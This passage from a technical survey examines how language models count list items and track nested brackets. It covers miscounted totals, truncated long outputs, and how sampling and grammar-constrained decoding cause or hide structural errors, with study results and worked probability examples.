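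The probes are weaker evidence. Venkatesh fitted them to only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. Every extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could succeed by using the prompt's length. The same problem affects probes on lists of common words if each word is a single token. Garcia partly avoids it by varying passage length and the number of distracting animals separately from the count.

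Small changes to the prompt can also remove the error. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, newlines or vertical bars separated the words. This is another reason to think the model can count to ten.

Counting only some of the items is harder. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, counted ten apples correctly. When Venkatesh replaced the word in the middle of the list with "banana", leaving nine apples, they answered 10 and 8. Tracking brackets requires a similar ability, because the model has to count only the openers that haven't been closed.

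The main alternative to these accounts is a limit set by the model's depth. Venkatesh, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) analyzed attention to show that the number of layers bounds how far a transformer can count. This bound could matter for long lists, but it cannot explain why Qwen-32B fails with eleven items and succeeds with twelve.

### Counting a list without finding its end

Newer models can count short lists much more reliably. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to count the items in lists of up to 20 letters or words. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter model 96%, and the 9-billion-parameter model 100%.

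These models are smaller than most of the ones Ait Hou and colleagues tested, so size does not explain the difference. It may come from the models being newer or from the three solved examples in each prompt. The separators may matter too, since at least some of the lists in this study have commas between the items. Changing one of these factors at a time would show which of them helps.

However, the same models often could not identify the item at a given position. On lists of 20, the 9-billion-parameter model correctly identified the nth item from the start 83.9% of the time, but the nth item from the end only 16.1% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Larger models have the problem too. Given the four letters `X, V, Z, Y`, Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter 27% of the time.

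Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation but do not test it. As a model reads a list, it may tag each item with its position from the start. The last item's tag would then give the length of the list, which makes counting easy. Finding an item by its position from the end would take more steps. For the third item from the end of a list of 20, the model would have to compute 20 − 3 + 1 = 18 and then look up item 18.

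Written reasoning helped the larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy over questions that ran in both directions rose from 63% to 94%. Fine-tuning on position questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17% to 71% on Python expressions such as `xs[-2]`, which pick an item by its position from the end. The architecture can therefore do this task much better than it does after ordinary training.

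The contrast is relevant to nested text, where a model also needs more than a count to choose the right closing bracket. But finding the latest open bracket differs from the task in this study, because the model can use the nesting instead of a numbered position.

### Lists of a requested size

A model asked for a list of 50 items has to stop after the fiftieth. If it doesn't number them, it has to keep count and check after each item whether it has reached 50.

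The closest evidence comes from tasks that require one entry for each day, week or floor. In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for long documents, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a plan for each floor of a 100-floor skyscraper. A longer version asked for daily diaries and building or city plans with several hundred parts. The researchers measured the share of required entries each model wrote.

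| Model | Shorter version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% | 66.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 81.8% | 48.2% |

In a daily diary, 66.2% would be about 242 of 365 days. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

The measure also doesn't distinguish entries skipped in the middle from entries missing at the end, but Wu and colleagues describe examples of both. Some models stopped after the first part of the task, and others wrote only the entries for which the prompt gave special instructions. If the prompt required a gym on floor 34 and a law firm on floor 54, such a model might describe only those two floors. GPT-4o identified the task as requiring a long output and gave only a few examples.

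These failures to complete the task are not necessarily failures to count. The dates and floor numbers appear in the text, so a model that has just written "Floor 34" only has to continue with 35. A model that jumps from 34 to 54 has probably skipped the floors in between rather than confused the two numbers, perhaps because its training contained few answers as long as the task requires.

Models also write short lists when the prompt sets no number. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) asked four models to describe every unsafe control action in a technical document. The models described about four per document on average. When a program supplied each combination of component and fault in turn, they covered about 111. The larger number partly reflects how the program generates combinations, so it is not a count of real hazards.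 The comparison still shows that a model may end a list long before it runs out of things to write, even if it has not lost count.

A count of items alone can hide why a list is the wrong length. A list of 50 test cases might have 48 entries because the model lost count, because it stopped early without losing count, or because it skipped two numbers and still ended at "50". Checking the numbering would reveal the last case. Repeated numbers would make the list longer than its final number indicates.

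### Totals that disagree with the list

Current models can write a nearly perfect list and then miscount it. Shi, Gan and Jiang (*From Seeing to Reporting*, October 2026) gave GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 images containing an average of 164 shapes of five types. The models had to list every shape with its type and location, then state how many of each type they had listed.

| Average error in the total | GPT-6.1 | Sonnet 5.5 |
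|---|---|---|
| Number of entries in the list | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total stated by the model | 7.78 | 10.48 |

For one image with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 wrote 173 entries, each matching a different shape, but the counts it then stated added up to 188. It wrote an exact list for 20 of the 50 images and stated wrong counts for 19 of those. Sonnet 5.5 wrote an exact list for 39 images, once the researchers read its "diamond" as "square", and stated wrong counts for all 39.

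The models had their own lists in context when they stated the counts, but this may have helped GPT-6.1 very little. Its errors over the five types added up to 10.84 per image when it gave the counts before the list and 10.10 when it gave them after. Sonnet 5.5 improved more, from 35.02 to 18.52, though the prompts differed in other ways too. GPT-6.1 may have been estimating its counts from the image again instead of counting the entries it had written.

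Listing the items first worked much better in the study by Ait Hou and colleagues, but those lists had at most 15 items and the model had to make only one count. With 164 entries of five types, a model has to make five separate counts of items scattered through a long text. The lists in Verma's replies were even shorter, and their stated sizes were correct wherever the program checked them.

The number of types may matter as much as the length of the list. In photographs with an average of 44 objects of one type, counting the list entries with a program was not significantly more accurate than using the model's stated total. In synthetic images with an average of 48 shapes of five types, counting with a program reduced the error by 44% for GPT-6.1 and by 98.5% for Sonnet 5.5. These comparisons used prompts that asked for the counts before the list. The photographs were also harder to list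 accurately, which could hide errors in the stated totals.

Shi and colleagues ran these tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might improve the totals. A program can avoid the problem by counting the entries instead. When the list was written first, this cut counting errors by 84% for GPT-6.1 and 71% for Sonnet 5.5. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models that count objects in images. Their internal states can match the correct number more closely than their answers do.

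Counting the entries helps only when the list is accurate. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 wrote lists in which most entries lacked a valid type and some locations appeared more than once. On average, the length of its list was off by about 109, while its stated total was off by 46. The researchers' program flagged 90% of lists for these faults at the lowest setting and 12% at the default setting.

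More reasoning did not fix the JSON syntax. Between 70% and 78% of Gemini 3.8's replies failed to parse at every setting that Shi and colleagues tried, and they had to recover the usable entries with a more tolerant program. The failure rate alone does not establish the cause, but it shows that malformed JSON is still common in long outputs from at least one current model.

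## What the decoder causes and what constrained decoding hides

A decoder can write a wrong closer even when the model ranks the right one first. If it enforces a grammar, it can also write the right closer when the model ranks a wrong one first, and the finished text doesn't show the model's error.

### Errors that sampling adds

Sampling usually has a temperature setting, T. Before drawing a token, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. The table assumes that whenever a closer is due, the model assigns a probability of 98% to the right closer and 2% to a single wrong one.

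| Temperature | Chance of a wrong closer | Chance that 100 closers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 96% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 7% | Under 0.1% |

In this example, sampling at temperature 1 produces a wrong closer in about seven of every eight outputs, even though the model always ranks the right closer first. Top-p sampling reduces these errors by drawing only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 95%, it would never draw the wrong closer here.

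Sampling does not explain the clearest failures in the earlier tests, which occurred under greedy decoding or at temperature zero. In those tests, GPT-2 models wrote too few parentheses, Qwen models miscounted lists and medical models added extra closers. Sampling may explain some of the errors in the balance judgments, where accuracy fell faster at the highest temperature.

Greedy decoding can also cause failures. Suppose that after each value in a list, the model assigns a probability of 60% to a comma and 40% to the closing bracket. Greedy decoding picks the comma every time, so the list never ends. With sampling, the list has 2.5 values on average, and fewer than 1% of lists have more than ten. The endless lists in the radiology templates came from runs at temperature zero, so greedy decoding may have contributed to them. Sampling would help less if the comma's probability rose with each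 repetition.

Sampling is more likely than greedy decoding to stop an output early. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, sampling cuts off 63% of outputs before the end, while greedy decoding cuts off none.

To find out whether sampling caused an error, a researcher needs the model's probabilities at the step where the text first went wrong. If the right closer was the most probable token there, greedy decoding would have avoided the error. Suppose a text has 1,000 closers. At 990 easy positions, the right closer has a probability of 99%. At the other ten, the hard positions, it has a probability of 20% and a wrong token is more probable. Sampling makes about 18 errors, ten at the easy positions and eight at the hard ones. Greedy decoding makes ten, all at the hard positions. The text alone does not show which of the sampling errors greedy decoding would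 have avoided. If a closer is missing, the step to inspect may be one where the decoder wrote a comma instead.

### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Constrained decoding checks tokens against a grammar before the decoder can write them. After the text `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}`, it works as follows.

1. A parser reads the text so far and keeps a stack of what is open, here `{` and `[`.
2. The parser determines the allowed tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines a token as allowed if some further text could still complete a valid output after it.
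3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token, greedily or by sampling, and the parser updates its stack.

These are made-up probabilities for the next token in the example.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
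|---|---|---|---|
| `]` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| `]}` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `,` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.125 |
| `}` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| End of text | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The token `]}` is legal because it closes the array and then the outer object. Under the formal account in *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026), the end-of-text token is legal only when the text is complete, so masking also prevents early stops.

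Tokens do not always match the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula that begins `(bv`. The parser still needs an operator, but the lexer, which assembles characters into symbols, has already narrowed the choice to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. In JSON, a lexer also distinguishes a real bracket from one inside a quoted string.

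The sum in step 4 is the feasible mass. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write it as

α(h) = Σ π(a | h), summed over every allowed token a,

where h is the prompt plus the text so far and π is the model's probability. In the table, α is 0.80. A value near 1 means that the mask barely changes the model's prediction, and a value near 0 means that the mask overrules almost all of it.

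### A wrong prediction behind a valid output

Suppose a schema requires exactly two items in the array, the engine (the software that applies the mask) permits no optional spaces, and each bracket is a separate token. After `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}`, the array has its two items, so `]` is the only legal next token. Say the model gives `}` a probability of 0.9 and `]` 0.1.

Suppose a model has written `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}` and gives the correct next token, `]`, a probability of 0.1 and `}` a probability of 0.9. Without a mask, greedy decoding writes `}` and the output fails to parse, while sampling fails nine times in ten. A mask that blocks invalid tokens sets the probability of `}` to zero and rescales that of `]` to 0.1/0.1 = 1, so both methods write `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}]}` every time. With the mask, a model that gives `]` a probability of 0.999 produces the same text.

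Only the feasible mass, the probability the model gives to allowed tokens before masking, differs (0.1 against 0.999), and it is lost unless the engine saves it before renormalizing. Parse rates under masking therefore cannot show whether a model tracks brackets, or whether a newer model tracks them better than an older one, since both will score near 100%.

### Balanced brackets at the wrong depth

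A mask gives no help when several legal tokens lead to different structures. Suppose the correct output is

`{"user": {"name": "Ana"}, "total": 5}`

and the decoder has written `{"user": {"name": "Ana"`. The inner object could end here or continue with another field, so both `}` and a comma are legal. If the model gives the comma 0.7 and the brace 0.3, the feasible mass is 1 and masking changes nothing. Greedy decoding writes the comma, and the result is

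`{"user": {"name": "Ana", "total": 5}}`.

Every bracket matches, but `total` now belongs to the user. The mask enforces balance but not the right depth for each field.

Masking can make this error harder to catch. A model that skips the inner object's closing brace may later write one closing brace and stop, as if the inner object had already ended. Without a mask, the output is one brace short, so the parser rejects it and the program can retry. A mask blocks the end-of-text token until the outer object is closed, so the decoder adds the missing brace at the end. The output then passes every syntax check, but with a field in the wrong object.

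#### What a strict schema adds

A strict schema can prevent this mistake. If it allows only the `name` field inside `user`, the comma after `"Ana"` is illegal, the feasible mass drops to 0.3, and the decoder must write `}`. Fixed list sizes work the same way.

The schema does not help when both parents accept the same field, such as when the user and the order each have an optional `note`. Recursive structures are the hardest case. In a discussion thread, a comment can hold replies, which can hold further replies. A schema permits any arrangement, so it cannot determine whether the next message answers the last reply or the original comment.

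Constrained decoding can also keep nonexistent names out of computer code if the software knows which names are valid. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested database queries under a grammar that accepted any identifier as a column name. In one subset, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist. They then rebuilt the grammar during generation so that it accepted only names available at that point, which made such errors impossible. The share of queries with the right result rose from 76% to 100%. However, when two real columns both fit, the model still has to choose between them.

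#### Schemas that engines cannot fully enforce

A schema also helps only as far as the engine supports it. An engine that lacks a feature can reject the schema, forbid some valid outputs or ignore the rule. An ignored rule is the hardest of these to notice. If an engine ignores a limit on list length, for instance, the output still parses even when the list is too long.

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests constrained decoding on 10,000 real-world schemas and the official JSON Schema test suite. It measures the speed, range of supported rules and output quality of six engines, including Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the structured-output services of OpenAI and Gemini. It reports gaps in the engines and ample room for improvement. The tests date from January 2025, so later versions of the engines may support more.

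Netz, Reimer and Rumpe (2024), in *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks*, asked models to write class diagrams in a specialized language and used Guidance to mask illegal tokens. The share of Llama 3's diagrams that parsed rose from 46.5% to 92.6%. Such a gap kept it from reaching 100%, because the grammar contained keywords that their setup did not yet support.

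### How masking favors some valid outputs

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Özgü and colleagues demonstrate this with five-bit strings. A string is valid if it is 00000 or begins with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model assigns all 32 the same probability.

If the decoder generated whole strings and discarded the invalid ones, each valid string would have a probability of 1/17. A masked decoder instead chooses one bit at a time. Both values of the first bit are legal, so it writes 0 half the time. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so the mask forces every remaining bit, and the decoder produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

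| String | Discarding invalid strings | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings that begin with 1 | 1/17 | 1/32 |

The feasible mass accounts for the difference. Reddy and colleagues show that a masked decoder produces a complete output with a probability equal to

(the model's own probability) / (the product of the feasible masses at every step).

For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first bit and 1/2 at each of the next four, so the product is 1/16. Dividing the model's probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every feasible mass is 1, so the probability stays at 1/32.

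The bias therefore favors outputs on which the mask overrode the model most. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. The model writes a two-letter string that may not be AA, and it chooses A first half the time. The masked decoder must then write B, so AB gets a probability of 50% even if the model gives B only a 0.01% chance after A. They also had a model summarize the history of artificial intelligence while the decoder blocked the letter A, and the result included the words "investiging computionl modeles". The mask had allowed the start of each word but blocked the letter needed to finish it.

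Stray openers could have the same effect in JSON. Suppose a model mistakenly starts an array in 5% of outputs and then nearly always continues as if the array were not there, which breaks the syntax. Discarding invalid outputs would remove almost all of these mistakes, whereas masking would keep them all and turn each into a valid but unwanted array.

#### Correcting the bias

Discarding invalid outputs avoids the bias but can take thousands of attempts on long texts, because small error rates compound.

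The alternative is to weight each legal token by the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid output after it. In the five-bit example, this chance is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1, and these weights restore the probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17 for the first bit. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) and *GrammarRL* (2026) draw the same distinction between a token after which the text can still be completed and one after which the model would probably complete it correctly. Computing the exact chance is impractical for real models because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

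Özgü and colleagues instead collected 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and trained a small model to predict whether the finished text would parse, given the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the simplest version that used all three inputs cut the average divergence from the ideal distribution from 0.16 to 0.04, although it slightly increased the divergence on two. It also improved results on three of four database queries. *GrammarRL* trains the language model itself with the mask switched on, so that training rewards the outputs that the masked decoder produces.

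Neither of these remedies guarantees correct nesting. Özgü and colleagues aim to reproduce the model's own preferences among valid outputs, so if the model usually puts `total` inside `user`, even a perfect correction preserves that error.

### The cumulative cost of a mask

Reddy and colleagues measure how far masking moves the decoder from the model's own predictions. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At a single step it equals ln(1/α), and over a whole output the steps add up:

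total cost = average over masked outputs of Σ ln(1/αₜ).

| Feasible mass at a step | Cost of that step |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

One closer with a feasible mass of 0.1 adds more to the total than 200 steps at 0.99 combined. The first token of a JSON reply can also add a lot, because a model that would normally begin its reply with "Ok" gives an opening brace little probability. The total can therefore be high even when the model has not lost track of open structure.

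The total also limits how much masking can change accuracy. If invalid outputs count as wrong, masked and unmasked accuracy differ by at most √(total/2). Once the total reaches 2, this limit is at least 1 and no longer constrains the difference. The wrong closer in the earlier example alone adds more than 2.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write a draft without masking, then produce the masked output with the draft in its context. They tested it on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy across the models and four sets of reasoning problems rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 1-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%.

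A draft also raised the average feasible mass in every model, for example from 0.46 to 0.82 in the smallest. Reddy and colleagues argue that this explains the better answers, and report a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness across drafts. Their comparison of models supports the explanation less well. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models had the largest gains in feasible mass but the smallest gains in accuracy, about six points each. The draft may help mainly because it gives the model room to work out the answer. More text alone is not enough, since the draft method still did better in three models when both methods had the same total number of tokens.

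### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Tam and colleagues (2024) found that models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. Reddy and colleagues cite this study and two later ones for losses of 10% to 30%. Other researchers responded with ways to keep the format from interfering with the reasoning. A schema can put a reasoning field before the answer, a second step can convert free text to JSON, or a special token can switch the mask on once the reasoning is complete.

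The dispute is partly about what to compare. Free-text and masked JSON replies differ in how much room they leave for reasoning, what the prompt requests, and whether a mask is applied. *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompt and expected format, and found that masking consistently did better. It also confirmed that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than free-form reasoning.

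The formula for complete outputs supports the result for matched formats. It divides a valid output's probability by feasible masses, which are never greater than 1, so masking can raise that probability but never lower it. Under greedy decoding, the mask doesn't change a text that would have been valid without it. Masking therefore cannot lower the expected share of outputs that are both valid and correct, given the same prompt and an exact mask. It can still do worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again, as the five-bit example shows.

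Reddy and colleagues' MATH500 results look different depending on the comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers. In every column except the last, the prompts described or required JSON without a draft.

| Model | No mask, any format accepted | No mask, valid format required | Mask | Mask after a free draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
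| 3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

They compare masked replies with unmasked replies in any format and conclude that masking causes most of the loss. Describing the format in the prompt alone lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. But when unmasked replies must also be valid, they score close to the masked ones. The large gap therefore seems to be between answers in valid JSON and answers in other forms, with or without a mask. This reading assumes that the prompts in the two unmasked columns were similar.

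Two of their other results fit less well. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% without a mask and 86.4% with one, although both scores required a valid format. An exact mask cannot cause that drop by itself, so the prompts, the decoding or the formats that counted as valid probably differed. In another test, a small reasoning model's score on MATH500 fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when it gave its answer under a mask, even though it had reasoned freely first. When a second model converted the free text to JSON under a mask, the score was 62.6%.

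Tighter schemas may reduce accuracy more. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field on GSM8K from a string to an integer, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report a drop from 81.6% to 63.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but that model's accuracy with the string field is 73.2% in their main results, so the real drop may be closer to 10 points.

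These tests provide little evidence about nesting. The JSON format for the math problems is an object that holds a list of steps and an answer, so at most two brackets are open at once.

### Endings, repetition and wrong values

A mask guarantees that a finished output is valid but not that the output will finish. Alpay and Senturk limit their proof of validity to outputs that reach the end-of-text token, and Zhang and colleagues exclude termination from their guarantee. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tests, only 90.8% to 98.0% of masked outputs followed the required format. The paper does not explain why the others failed, but a length limit is one possible cause. Netz and colleagues discarded runs that reached the token limit, which left 991 of Llama 3's 1,000 class diagrams.

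*Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) makes the decoder reserve enough tokens to finish. In one example, the grammar requires balanced parentheses followed by `x`, and the budget is three tokens. After `(`, two tokens remain. The decoder allows `)` because that leaves one token for the `x`. Another `(` would also leave one token, but finishing would then take three, `))x`, so the decoder rules it out even though the grammar permits it.

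This method would prevent the dozens of missing braces in the radiology templates, but it could hide that the content was cut short. A list that should have 500 entries might end after 300 because the budget ran out, and the result would still parse. The program would need to record that the budget had forced the ending.

A mask does not stop a list from repeating either, because every comma in it is legal. It also blocks the end-of-text token while the list is open, so the model can't escape the loop by ending the text there. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, describe a similar problem with numbers. A pattern for one or more digits never forces the number to end, so they add the symbols that may follow a number, such as a comma or a closing parenthesis, and let the model choose when to write one. For lists, a maximum length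 in the schema limits the repetition, but the list may still contain 50 copies of one item.

Valid output can also contain wrong values, as in the records that Singh and colleagues examined. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field. The masked output was `{"answer": "27"}`, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. The model gave the correct answer, 14, after writing a draft.

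Some wrong values come from sampling. When Reddy and colleagues sampled 13 masked outputs for each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, average accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. They used the same mask for every sample, so the gain came from more accurate values, not from better bracket matching.

### Measuring feasible mass at closers

No published study appears to report feasible mass separately for closing tokens at each nesting depth. Reddy and colleagues average it over whole outputs, which are mostly text inside strings, where almost any token is legal. A mean of 0.80 could therefore include much lower values at the few closing tokens.

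The measurement would need little new software. The engine already determines the allowed tokens and adds up their probabilities, so it would only have to save that sum with the current stack. The decoder that Li and colleagues built could also provide an estimate. It draws a token from the model and tries another if the parser rejects it. On average, the share of first draws rejected equals one minus the feasible mass, so it would be enough to count first-draw rejections at each depth. Li and colleagues chose this design because modern models usually write correct code without a mask, which suggests that feasible mass is normally high in code.

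Feasible mass alone would not reveal the misplaced `total`, because it was 1 when the error occurred. A useful test therefore needs texts whose correct structure is known, such as records that the model must copy into a given layout. Wherever a closer is due, the engine would save both the feasible mass and the probability of the correct closer. Because a token can merge several characters, that probability should include every token that begins with the correct closer and continues correctly, such as `}}` where two braces are due.

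The model should read the correct text up to each closer, even if it would have written something else. Otherwise, an early mistake changes which closers are required later, and the measurements at deeper levels come from texts that already contain errors. A separate run on the model's own output would show how much these early mistakes add to the error rate.

The records should vary in depth and length separately, with filler text to keep the distance to each opener the same.

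| Feasible mass at closers | Probability of the correct closer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Remaining errors come from sampling |
| High | Low | The model loses its place in the content but predicts legal tokens |
| Low | Low | The model predicts illegal tokens, and the mask hides it |

Recording which illegal tokens received the missing probability would narrow the cause further. High probability on closers of the wrong type suggests that the model has lost track of the open bracket's type, and high probability on the end-of-text token suggests that it would have stopped early. If the missing probability went to ordinary words, the model may simply have been about to leave the JSON format.

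Saved probabilities also reveal weaknesses that outputs seldom show. If the correct closer has a probability of 99.9% at two levels of nesting and 99.5% at eight, the saved probabilities show the difference at every closer. Sampling would produce, on average, one error per 1,000 closers at two levels and five per 1,000 at eight, so a test that counts errors would need thousands of closers at each depth to establish the difference. Greedy decoding would make no errors at either depth.
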